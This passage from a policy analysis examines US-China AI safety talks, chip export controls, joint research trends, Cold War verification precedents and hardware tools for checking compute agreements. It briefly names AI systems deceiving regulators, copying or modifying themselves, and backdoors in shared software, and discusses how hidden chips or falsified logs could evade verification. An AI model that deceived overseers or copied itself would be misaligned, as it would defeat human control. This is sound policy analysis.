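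A milder form of the trust hypothesis may still hold, in which chip controls hinder technical cooperation even if leaders keep meeting. Leaders' meetings are a poor measure of trust, since presidents meet for many reasons and like to appear friendly. Joint tests and inspections require much more trust, and the two countries have never reached that stage. The complaints in Geneva suggest that controls use up time and goodwill among the lower-level officials who would have to begin such work. If the November session turns out to have been delayed because of the remote-access rule, that would be better evidence for the hypothesis than anything that happened at a summit.

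There is equally little evidence on the bargaining hypothesis. China has offered no safety measure in return for chips, but Washington has not publicly asked for one. Washington has traded relief from controls for revenue, magnets and a truce, which shows that controls can win concessions, but whether they can win safety measures remains untested. The other argument for controls, that they gain time, does not depend on what diplomats say to each other, so the diplomatic record is not evidence for or against it.

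Four years of summits have produced a declaration, a principle about nuclear weapons, two rounds of official dialogue and an agreement to open a channel that could become an exchange of information. The governments have announced no joint research and no verified limits.

### Other explanations

Trade explains much of the timing in 2026. The Kuala Lumpur arrangements were due to expire on 10 November, so both governments needed a round of talks in September regardless of their interest in AI. The same two men led the session on AI, which was part of that round. The AI dialogue might not have happened without the truce, and it may end if the truce collapses.

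Rare earths affect both chip rules and talks. China's ability to cut off supplies made Washington more cautious about new controls, and the wish to end the shortage led the United States to negotiate. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had frozen some new technology restrictions to protect its trade talks. Talks can therefore cause loosening, the reverse of the order in the trust hypothesis. An analyst who looked only at the dates would wrongly credit the looser rule with bringing about the talks.

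Disputes over Taiwan can disrupt talks on every other subject, as they did in 2022. Taiwan is also the subject each government is most likely to leave out of a positive public account, so outsiders can't tell how much it influenced a given meeting.

More capable models may matter most. At Bletchley the worst dangers were largely forecasts. By September 2026 models had caused real incidents, and ChinaTechNews notes that the Washington agreement followed weeks of prominent people calling for stricter regulation. Rising fear of AI would make both governments more willing to talk about it and American officials more eager to deny China the chips. Tighter controls and more safety talks would then appear together, as they did in November 2026, without either causing the other.

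Domestic politics adds another difficulty. A change of president in 2025 altered American policy on both chips and safety. The 2026 remote-access rule appeared after the Republicans' midterm losses and during the scandal at Nvidia. Neither event was related to China's behavior in the AI dialogue.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

In a Brookings article in the summer of 2026, MacCarthy and Carl Schonander set out arguments for relaxing the export controls. MacCarthy calls the controls a policy of the past and expects the safety dialogue to continue even if Washington tightens them. He thinks Beijing doesn't want its AI systems to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time, and that Beijing accepts a temporary gap in capability while Huawei catches up. If he is right, negotiators who held up a safety agreement until there was a deal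 on chips would be waiting for a deal that neither side much wants.

The blocked H200s support MacCarthy's argument, and he was right that the scandal would not stop the presidents from discussing AI. Thorbecke had written that it extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation. MacCarthy also points to a new report on frontier AI safety from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report assesses risks in much the same terms as Western researchers do. He takes this as a sign that China is ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as well as what models write, an interest that developed while the chip controls were in place.

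But if Beijing were indifferent to American chips, the remote-access rule would have mattered little, and two ministries would have had less reason to condemn it. The ministries may have objected on principle to American law reaching into Malaysia. It seems at least as likely that Beijing wants Chinese companies to be able to rent American chips abroad even while it blocks imports. Imported chips compete with Huawei's in the Chinese market, while chips rented in Malaysia let companies train models now without putting foreign hardware into Chinese data centres.

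Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers the controls a poor bargaining tool. The progress of China's own chip factories and Washington's frequent changes of policy support that view. A developer could also drop a promised safety measure overnight, after the chips had arrived in China and the seller could no longer recall them. And if Washington offers to trade its controls for concessions, it weakens its claim that they protect national security, which it uses to persuade allies to join them.

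Rented computing power is easier to take back than chips that have been sold, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes. Access to a foreign data centre could therefore serve as a reward that lasts only while the other side complies. The November rule already lets BIS approve such arrangements case by case. China would still depend on a supply that Washington controls, which MacCarthy says China fears, and the extra compute would shorten the response window in Gan's model. As a first trade, though, a licence to rent a limited number of chips in return for a specific safety test would risk less than selling hundreds of thousands of them.

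Chris McGuire, who helped to tighten the controls under Biden, and Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, want tighter controls whatever happens in the talks. MacCarthy reports that Burns wants Congress to push for a "complete ban" on sales of advanced chips to China, and that McGuire wanted to ban Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The diplomatic record gives them a respectable argument. China took part at Bletchley, Woodside, Geneva and Lima while strict controls were in force, and in Shenzhen on the day of a new control. If Beijing talks because it fears AI or wants a trade deal, then tightening the controls does little harm to the talks and preserves the lead that gives the United States time.

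The weakness of this position is its reliance on China's willingness to attend meetings, which requires little of China. An agreement on verified limits would require Chinese leaders to let foreigners check their data centres and to believe that Washington would keep its side, and nothing since 2022 shows that they would do so under ever tighter controls. A complete ban would also leave American negotiators with nothing more to withhold and, if Congress wrote it into law, very little to offer.

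The Chinese government officially describes the controls as an abuse of national security and a breach of what the two presidents agreed, and it calls on Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation". On this view, lifting a control would correct a wrong, so China would owe no concession in return. China also presents itself as the more willing partner on safety, and Xi's repeated phrase about human control gives that claim rhetorical support. But Beijing has been less receptive to others' proposals to slow down, and Stan reports that it dismissed one from the AI industry as fearmongering. It may suspect that a pause would preserve an American lead.

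Such statements are bargaining positions as well as beliefs, and China was willing to bargain over export controls in 2025, with rare earths as its side of the deal. Whether it would make a similar deal over AI safety may soon depend on Congress. MacCarthy notes that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China. The Democratic leader in the House, and apparently the Republican Speaker, support the bill's restrictions on technology exports to China.

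## Joint safety research between rivals: publication data and Cold War cases

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that American and Chinese scientists write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries. They can do this without their governments announcing a joint project. If chip controls damage the trust that joint research needs, these papers are one place to look for the damage.

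### Who writes with whom

Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers by country. China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest partner in 2017 and stayed ahead for the rest of the series. Most American safety papers have no foreign author. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends within weeks of the first chip controls and cannot show their effect.

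China also ranks first in large part because it and the United States publish the most AI research, so they would write many joint papers even if authors chose partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* compares actual joint papers and citations with what random links would produce, and finds that the two countries "have long diverged" on both.

These counts use a loose definition of AI safety. They come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, which trained a model to recognise safety papers among those with English titles and abstracts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the category as very broad and the results as estimates. It found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30 per cent of them (about 13,500) with an American author. ETO's newer table, for 2019 to 2024, has only 11,829 American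 articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a more productive year. The method or the underlying data must have changed, and a similar change could easily produce a small movement in the number of joint papers.

In the newer table, China's annual output of safety research rose 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, against 66 per cent in the United States. Americans who want a Chinese co-author therefore have many more to choose from than before the controls.

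Publication counts that run past 2022 cover broader fields than safety, and they point to a decline in international collaboration. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the international share of machine-learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation", after a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021.

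The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) used more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, joint work peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2024. ASPI also corrects for the growth of research in general:

collaboration intensity = joint papers ÷ √(American output × Chinese output)

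This measure gives joint papers less weight when authors from other countries also take part. Correcting for growth in output matters a great deal. China's share of the papers in the dataset rose from 13 to nearly 40 per cent between 2005 and 2024 while the total grew fivefold, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. Even with no growth in American output, joint papers would have had to nearly quadruple to keep intensity constant. On this measure, collaboration is drifting back towards its 2005 level.

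ETO recorded a rise of about 3 per cent in joint AI papers from 2020 to 2021, when joint research as a whole was already falling. This was still a sharp slowdown, as the number of joint AI papers had quadrupled over the previous decade. The slowdown began before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls did not start it, though they may have made it worse.

### Too many causes at once

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 and mainly prosecuted academics under it who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. In 2020 the pandemic closed borders, and the United States barred many graduate students and researchers with links to the Chinese military. The China Initiative ended in early 2022, the chip controls followed in October, and ChatGPT appeared in November.

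ChatGPT may also have reduced international collaboration, because scientists who are not native English speakers can now ask a model, rather than a foreign colleague, to help with the writing. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) suggests this explanation based on papers in the journal PLOS ONE. International collaboration in those papers fell after 2022 across Asia, Europe, Africa and Latin America, a decline that American chip rules can hardly explain. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* also lists China's own reasons to rely less on American partners among the causes of declining collaboration between the two countries.

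No published study appears to separate the effect of chip controls from that of other US-China tensions. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of those tensions as a whole. The closest thing to a test of export controls is *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper on the Entity List. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Cao and colleagues matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones, from a sample of about 28,000, and compared how each group's patents changed after the listings.

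Chinese firms listed by the US government patented less, their patents drew fewer citations, and they worked less with American inventors. The drop in patents came entirely from firms that had worked with Americans before, which suggests that losing those partnerships caused much of it. When the government listed firms in a technology field, unlisted Chinese firms in that field with American partners also patented less, as did American firms with Chinese partners.

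The data end in 2021 and cover commercial patents, so they provide little direct evidence about safety research under the chip controls. But they show that one kind of export control can break up research partnerships. An American engineer who shares unpublished technical details with a listed company may be breaking the law, so a cautious employer will end the contact altogether. A chip rule restricts the hardware a Chinese scientist can use, but it does not create this legal risk when that scientist exchanges drafts with an American colleague.

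US lists of restricted institutions are also starting to limit science funding. In *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation*, published in a Chinese official newspaper in July 2026, Tang (2026) reported that the US National Science Foundation planned to bar institutions on the Entity List or a Pentagon list of alleged military companies from the projects it funds, starting in fiscal year 2027. Tang expects a wider chilling effect on American academics. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, reports that since the start of fiscal 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to fund basic research involving anyone on another of its lists. Two of China's best universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, are now on a US national security list, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

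Fudan is also where American and Chinese researchers compared their countries' rules for frontier AI on 10 March 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The Safe AI Forum, which represented the American side, is a private group, so a ban on federal research money does not stop it from meeting anyone. American university laboratories that depend on federal grants have much less freedom. The people best placed to do joint technical work may therefore be the first to drop out, because of a list of institutions rather than a limit on chips.

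There is some evidence on how developers reacted to the chip controls themselves. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls. Researchers in both countries also use Chinese open models at similar rates. Such reuse is not joint research, but it means that they continue to build on each other's work even where they write fewer papers together.

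A sound test of the chip controls would compare groups that train large models with groups that work on theory at the same Chinese universities. Both face the same visa rules, investigations and funding bans, but only those training large models need thousands of advanced chips. If the controls harm joint work, the groups training large models should have lost more American co-authors since October 2022. The controls could also have the opposite effect, since a Chinese group without enough chips has good reason to look for an American partner who has them.

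### A test for choosing topics

Officials who want to protect an American lead won't approve joint work merely because somebody has labelled it safety. Bucknall and colleagues propose asking whether a project would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

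| | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives room for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

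Protocols are the best subject for joint work between rivals because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a shared definition of an AI incident, which the new channel between Washington and Beijing needs. Verification is nearly as suitable. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used has no obvious use in building a better model, and negotiators can limit what it reveals. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 set such limits. Its members flew over one another's territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first.

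Evaluations are harder to do jointly. A good test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon has to draw out the best the model can do, and techniques for that tend to improve models. Researchers found some years ago that telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks, and developers built the instruction into their products. A rival who learned a better technique through a joint test could use it to improve its own models. A state with bad intentions could also use a reliable score for weapons knowledge to check whether its own model was improving.

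The test questions are sensitive because a list of the steps that experts consider difficult could help an attacker. Secure computing environments that keep test data private could help, though Bucknall and colleagues describe only early demonstrations. Whoever runs the test also needs access to the model, and perhaps to the developer's systems.

Most of these risks disappear if the two countries divide the project. Each writes its own questions and tests its own models at home. They work together on the method: how to find out whether the answers were in a model's training data, how many attempts to allow it, and how to compare its help with what a person could find in a library. Neither side learns the other's questions or results, and both end up with better tests. But each loses any assurance that the other ran the test or reported the score truthfully.

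The ratings are the authors' judgements. The test measures only risk, and the authors leave the benefits of each kind of cooperation to later research. But the least risky topics may also be the least useful. For example, two governments could spend years working on a shared vocabulary without making any model safer.

### What each side worries about

Joint work also needs some agreement on what the danger is. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on much of this at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. Participants have included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 they called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying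 itself without permission and deceiving regulators. They discussed verification at a later meeting in Venice.

Chip controls were in force throughout, so they did not stop senior scientists from meeting or signing strong statements. But the participants already took the dangers seriously, and they could not commit their governments or companies to anything.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) examines public statements by experts and officials. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI began to improve itself explosively, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". A Chinese standards committee told AI companies to watch for models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. American senators and company heads have voiced similar fears. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that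 acknowledge extreme risks, using terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", their results can show that such concern exists in both countries but not how common it is, and they say they did not try to measure this.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It codes 430 passages from 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, and judges how far the United States and China agree on each subject. Agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability. Agreement was generally stronger on the risks than on what governments should do.

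Despite their moderate agreement, the American and Chinese approaches differ in a way that would complicate a joint test. American documents focus on how much a model adds to a person's ability to build a weapon. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to print forbidden text would pass under the Chinese approach, but it could fail under the American one if it gave harmless-looking advice that saved a competent chemist six months.

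The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and 85 per cent of the American passages come from the executive branch. Biden's executive order, which is prominent among them, has since been revoked. China's position has also changed, if the World Internet Conference report that MacCarthy cites is representative. Chinese interest in the gravest risks may therefore have grown while official American interest shrank.

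### Locks, explosions and embargoes

The United States shared the basic design of a nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union under far worse conditions. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why sharing the design was possible: both countries clearly benefited from preventing a rogue officer from starting a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs.

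A lock on a bomb adds nothing to the bomb's force, but few AI safety methods are so separate from what they protect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots good enough to sell. The nearest AI equivalents to the lock are probably measures that protect a model from theft. Developers can share the basic principles of these measures, although they would keep the details of their own secret.

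The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further, since each country let the other's scientists onto its nuclear test site. A treaty signed in 1974 had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and some American officials suspected the Soviets of cheating. They did so partly because seismic waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so an explosion there looked larger from a distance than it was. In August and September 1988 each country set off one explosion while the other measured it, with instruments at the site as well as seismometers far away. This gave the two sides common data for arguing about yields. They signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

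Private scientists had already made official cooperation easier. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site, showing that the government would allow foreign instruments there. The unofficial AI dialogues could help in the same way if their participants moved from issuing statements to running experiments. For instance, each country could train a small, harmless model while the other's scientists tried to work out how many FLOP the training had used.

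Conditions for joint research were easier in 1988, though. Both governments had already accepted the limit and were arguing about how to check it, whereas no limit on AI training exists. Their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither feared that inspection would keep it behind the other. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, which makes it detectable from a distance, while a training run looks from outside like any other use of a data centre. The experiment also came fourteen years after the treaty was signed, and frontier AI has changed drastically in just four years.

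Chip controls also have a Cold War counterpart in CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated a technology embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. While the embargo was in force, the superpowers set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, limited strategic missiles in 1972, and in 1987 agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors. The 1987 agreement came in the same year as a scandal over the Japanese company Toshiba, which had helped supply the Soviets with embargoed machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

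So an embargo does not rule out verified limits, even between enemies. This is the best historical evidence against the strong form of the trust hypothesis. It doesn't show that the embargo was harmless, because nobody knows what the two sides would have agreed without it. The dates can also mislead. In January 1980 President Carter tightened technology exports and asked the Senate to delay a vote on the second strategic arms treaty, both in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Someone who didn't know about the invasion might blame the export restrictions for stalling the treaty.

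CoCom also differed from the chip controls in restricting goods that the arms talks did not cover. It restricted Western computers and machine tools, which helped the Soviet military, while the treaties limited missiles, which the Soviets built themselves and satellites could count. With AI, the United States withholds the same chips that an agreement would have to count. Beijing could reasonably object that a limit on computing power, agreed while it holds about a tenth of the world's supply, would make the American advantage permanent. Moscow had no such complaint once it reached nuclear parity.

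### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the rivalry probably puts a binding agreement out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country should make its own AI safer for its own reasons and exchange methods where that helps. Officials would warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing AI for dangerous abilities. Unofficial meetings would handle less sensitive subjects.

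The United States has more experience in technical safety research, while China has four years of practice in registering, testing and regulating AI services. Sheehan's rule of thumb for deciding what to share is that Americans should want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. This is a blunter version of the test in Bucknall and colleagues. It usefully takes the safety benefit into account, but nobody can yet measure whether a model is 25 per cent safer.

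The plan does not depend on either side believing the other's promises. Sheehan argues that American officials can usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk by questioning them about it, which is useful even if it guarantees nothing. Without any contact, each side will assume the other has abandoned safety, and will rush its own AI development.

Sheehan firmly rejects trading looser chip controls for safety measures. He argues that real safety work takes sustained effort by people who want it to succeed, so a half-hearted concession made in return for chips would be worthless, and Washington should walk away if chips are all China wants. This conflicts with Belfield's treaty and every other plan to use chips as a reward. Sheehan is persuasive about research, which depends on curiosity that can't be bought, but less so about limits. A government can cap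 a training run reluctantly and still keep to the cap, as both superpowers did when they limited missiles they would rather have kept.

Critics can object that parallel work does not address the race itself. Two countries that test their models carefully may still feel obliged to release them early, and better safeguards may lead a laboratory to take bigger risks. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient". Jeffrey Prescott, writing in the same Carnegie series, is far less patient with modest steps, and accuses both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" when Trump and Xi met.

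Gan's model of a 36-month pause can put rough numbers on the objection. Suppose that shared methods cut every risk of catastrophe in its main example by a quarter, so that a race carries a 30 per cent chance instead of 40:

race: 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.3 (previously 1.0)
agreement, before the cost of monitoring: 0.925 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.575 (previously 2.5)
successful breach: 0.85 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.45 (previously 3.2)

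Racing is now less deadly but more tempting. Inspectors would need a 41 per cent chance of catching a breach in time, up from 32 per cent, and each side would give up less to have them because having no agreement is not as bad as before. The critical window grows from 6.9 months to 11.1, and an agreement that could have held for almost 19 months fails after about three.

That is not yet a reason to keep safety methods secret. Sharing them raises the value of a race by 0.3, while Gan's original agreement, once the countries have paid for monitoring, is worth 0.64 more than a race. Even if sharing ruled out a pause, it would be the better choice unless the chance of a pause without sharing was above 0.3 ÷ 0.64, or about 47 per cent. Few people who have followed the talks between Washington and Beijing would put it that high. The conclusion changes if sharing lowers the risk by much less than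 a quarter, and there is no evidence yet on how much it would.

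## Technical tests: can chips help to check an international agreement?

The chance of a pause depends partly on whether each government could detect cheating by the other. To check an agreement on training, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each side has, where they are and what they are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: keeping new chips inside a monitored system, finding existing chips outside it, and making sure that monitored chips do no forbidden work.

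Engineers have proposed many tools for these tasks but built few of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 tools as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings reflect one author's reading of the literature up to April 2026, so they leave out several later experiments.

### Registries, inspections and hidden chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, and a record tracks the chip through testing, packaging, sale, installation and destruction. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a sample of chips with the register. The 2026 taxonomy rates registries as near-term and physical inspection as currently deployable. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could track most new chips from a handful of sites.

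Each side would have to declare the chips it already holds when the agreement starts. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, so Beijing would probably want the same promise as for incident warnings, that American prosecutors could not use the declaration.

Without declarations, outsiders can learn who owns most chips but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Its search for large data centres had located only 15 per cent of the total.

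Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

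A cluster of 1,000 chips can still do a lot. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in about a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

With a cap of 10^25, the same cluster would need almost ten months, which gives informants and intelligence agencies longer to find it. A strict cap is therefore much harder to check than a loose one. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and spy agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

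### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted "landmark" server. The server sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 4 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

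The taxonomy rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions that could withstand determined tampering still need research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other open questions, including how accurate the checks would be around countries under export controls and how to keep false alarms rare across millions of chips. Some data centres also stay offline for security, so their chips could not respond to the checks.

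The check fails if somebody copies the secret key to another device. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They had the parts of each chip race to update a shared counter and recorded the order of the updates. They tested 24 rented H200s, running the test ten times with each of two starting numbers. For each starting number, they used eight runs to register the chip and two to recognise it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

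This result is promising, but it comes from a small sample and does not yet show that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or heat up. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a timing uncertainty of 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, would be enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shanghai.

### Counting operations on the chip

An on-chip meter would count the operations a chip performs and report the total, or stop the chip when it had used up its allowance. H100s already have counters that engineers use to find faults, but these are not designed to prevent an owner from falsifying the count. One proposal is to spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip and give every circuit its own allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The taxonomy identifies no working prototype and lists metering among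 the tools that need research.

Even a perfect count of each chip's operations would not show whether the chips were working on the same job. An H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If the meters on 1,000 chips each record that total, the chips could have been used for a single run of 10^24 FLOP or for a thousand harmless jobs.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to close this gap. The design puts a second processor between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, inside a sealed enclosure. This "guarantee processor" reads all the instructions and data that pass through. It can keep a signed log of the operations and data, and it can block work that breaks a rule. If anyone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. Inspectors can read the log without seeing the model,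 and software updates can add new rules.

FlexHEGs also need more research. According to the taxonomy, nobody had built one or tested one against physical attack by April 2026. It cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests more limited first steps: an open-source guarantee processor, new software for processors that chips already contain, and seals and cameras to reveal tampering with chips already in use.

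### Re-running part of a training job

Inspectors could also check a developer's account of what its chips did. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data came next. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes, so they can tell if the developer alters a record later. The inspectors then pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat them from the saved parameters and compare the results with the developer's records.

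Inspectors can't check a training run by repeating the whole run. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different parameters, and both are valid. But repeating a few steps from a recorded starting point should give nearly the same result each time.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested such a system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and re-runs 1 per cent of the updates. In their main tests, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. It caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough training data to matter. Random re-runs alone would have a 1 − 0.99^n chance of catching a developer that falsified n updates, which is about 10 per cent for ten updates and 95 per cent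 for 300.

Liu and Sharma built the system to make research reproducible, and it would need a lot of work before it could check compliance with a treaty. Llama 3.1 is 200 times the size of their largest model. Meta used 16,384 chips to train models of that generation, while Liu and Sharma used two in their main speed tests. They also assume that the developer can't alter a small program that runs on its own machines, which is reasonable for a conference paper but much less so for an agreement between states. Cryptographic proofs of training would require less trust, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

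Records of declared jobs cannot show whether a data centre also ran undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows what its chips were doing for most of the available time. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out such a run within the month, but only about 4 per cent to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

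Another option is to divide the chips into small groups with slow links between them, so that the groups can't easily train one large model together. This has become less reliable because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

### One device, two uses

Most of these tools could serve either an export control or a treaty.

| Tool | 2026 rating | Enforcing one state's export rule | Checking a shared agreement |
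|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Currently deployable | Look for diverted chips at foreign buyers | Visit declared sites on both sides |
| Registry | Near-term | Trace who resold a chip | Compare each side's declaration with production |
| Location check | Near-term (software) | Find chips in a barred country | Find chips outside declared sites |
| On-chip meter, FlexHEG | Requires research | Stop chips whose user has no licence | Show that each side kept to the limit |
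| Training records | Requires research | Little obvious use | Confirm what a declared run did |

In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, the chip manufacturer supplies a software update, and BIS periodically asks exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark server. The same update could work under a treaty. The differences would be who sends the requests, who sees the replies, whether American chips must also respond, and what happens after a suspicious result.

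China's dispute with Nvidia shows why those differences matter. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20 on 31 July 2025. Its statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes, pointed to the American proposals for tracking and said that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator cited three Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

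Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). The following week, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that its chips should never have such features. The company published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop their plans for hardware tracking, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

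The regulator's statement included no test results from an H20, but there were some grounds for the suspicion. American researchers had written that security features already in the H100 could support a location check, and a buyer can't easily tell what a chip's built-in software might do after an update. The regulator also treated tracking and remote shutdown as one threat, although a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

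If Washington later proposed the same check for a treaty, Chinese officials would have to accept a technology that their own regulator had publicly called a security risk.

### Hardware that both sides can inspect

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that rivals could avoid this by using hardware that neither controls. Both could examine an existing open-source design, or their engineers could develop a new one together and justify every choice. Aarne and Petrie prefer joint design where suspicion is high, because reviewers can miss a subtle weakness in a finished design. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

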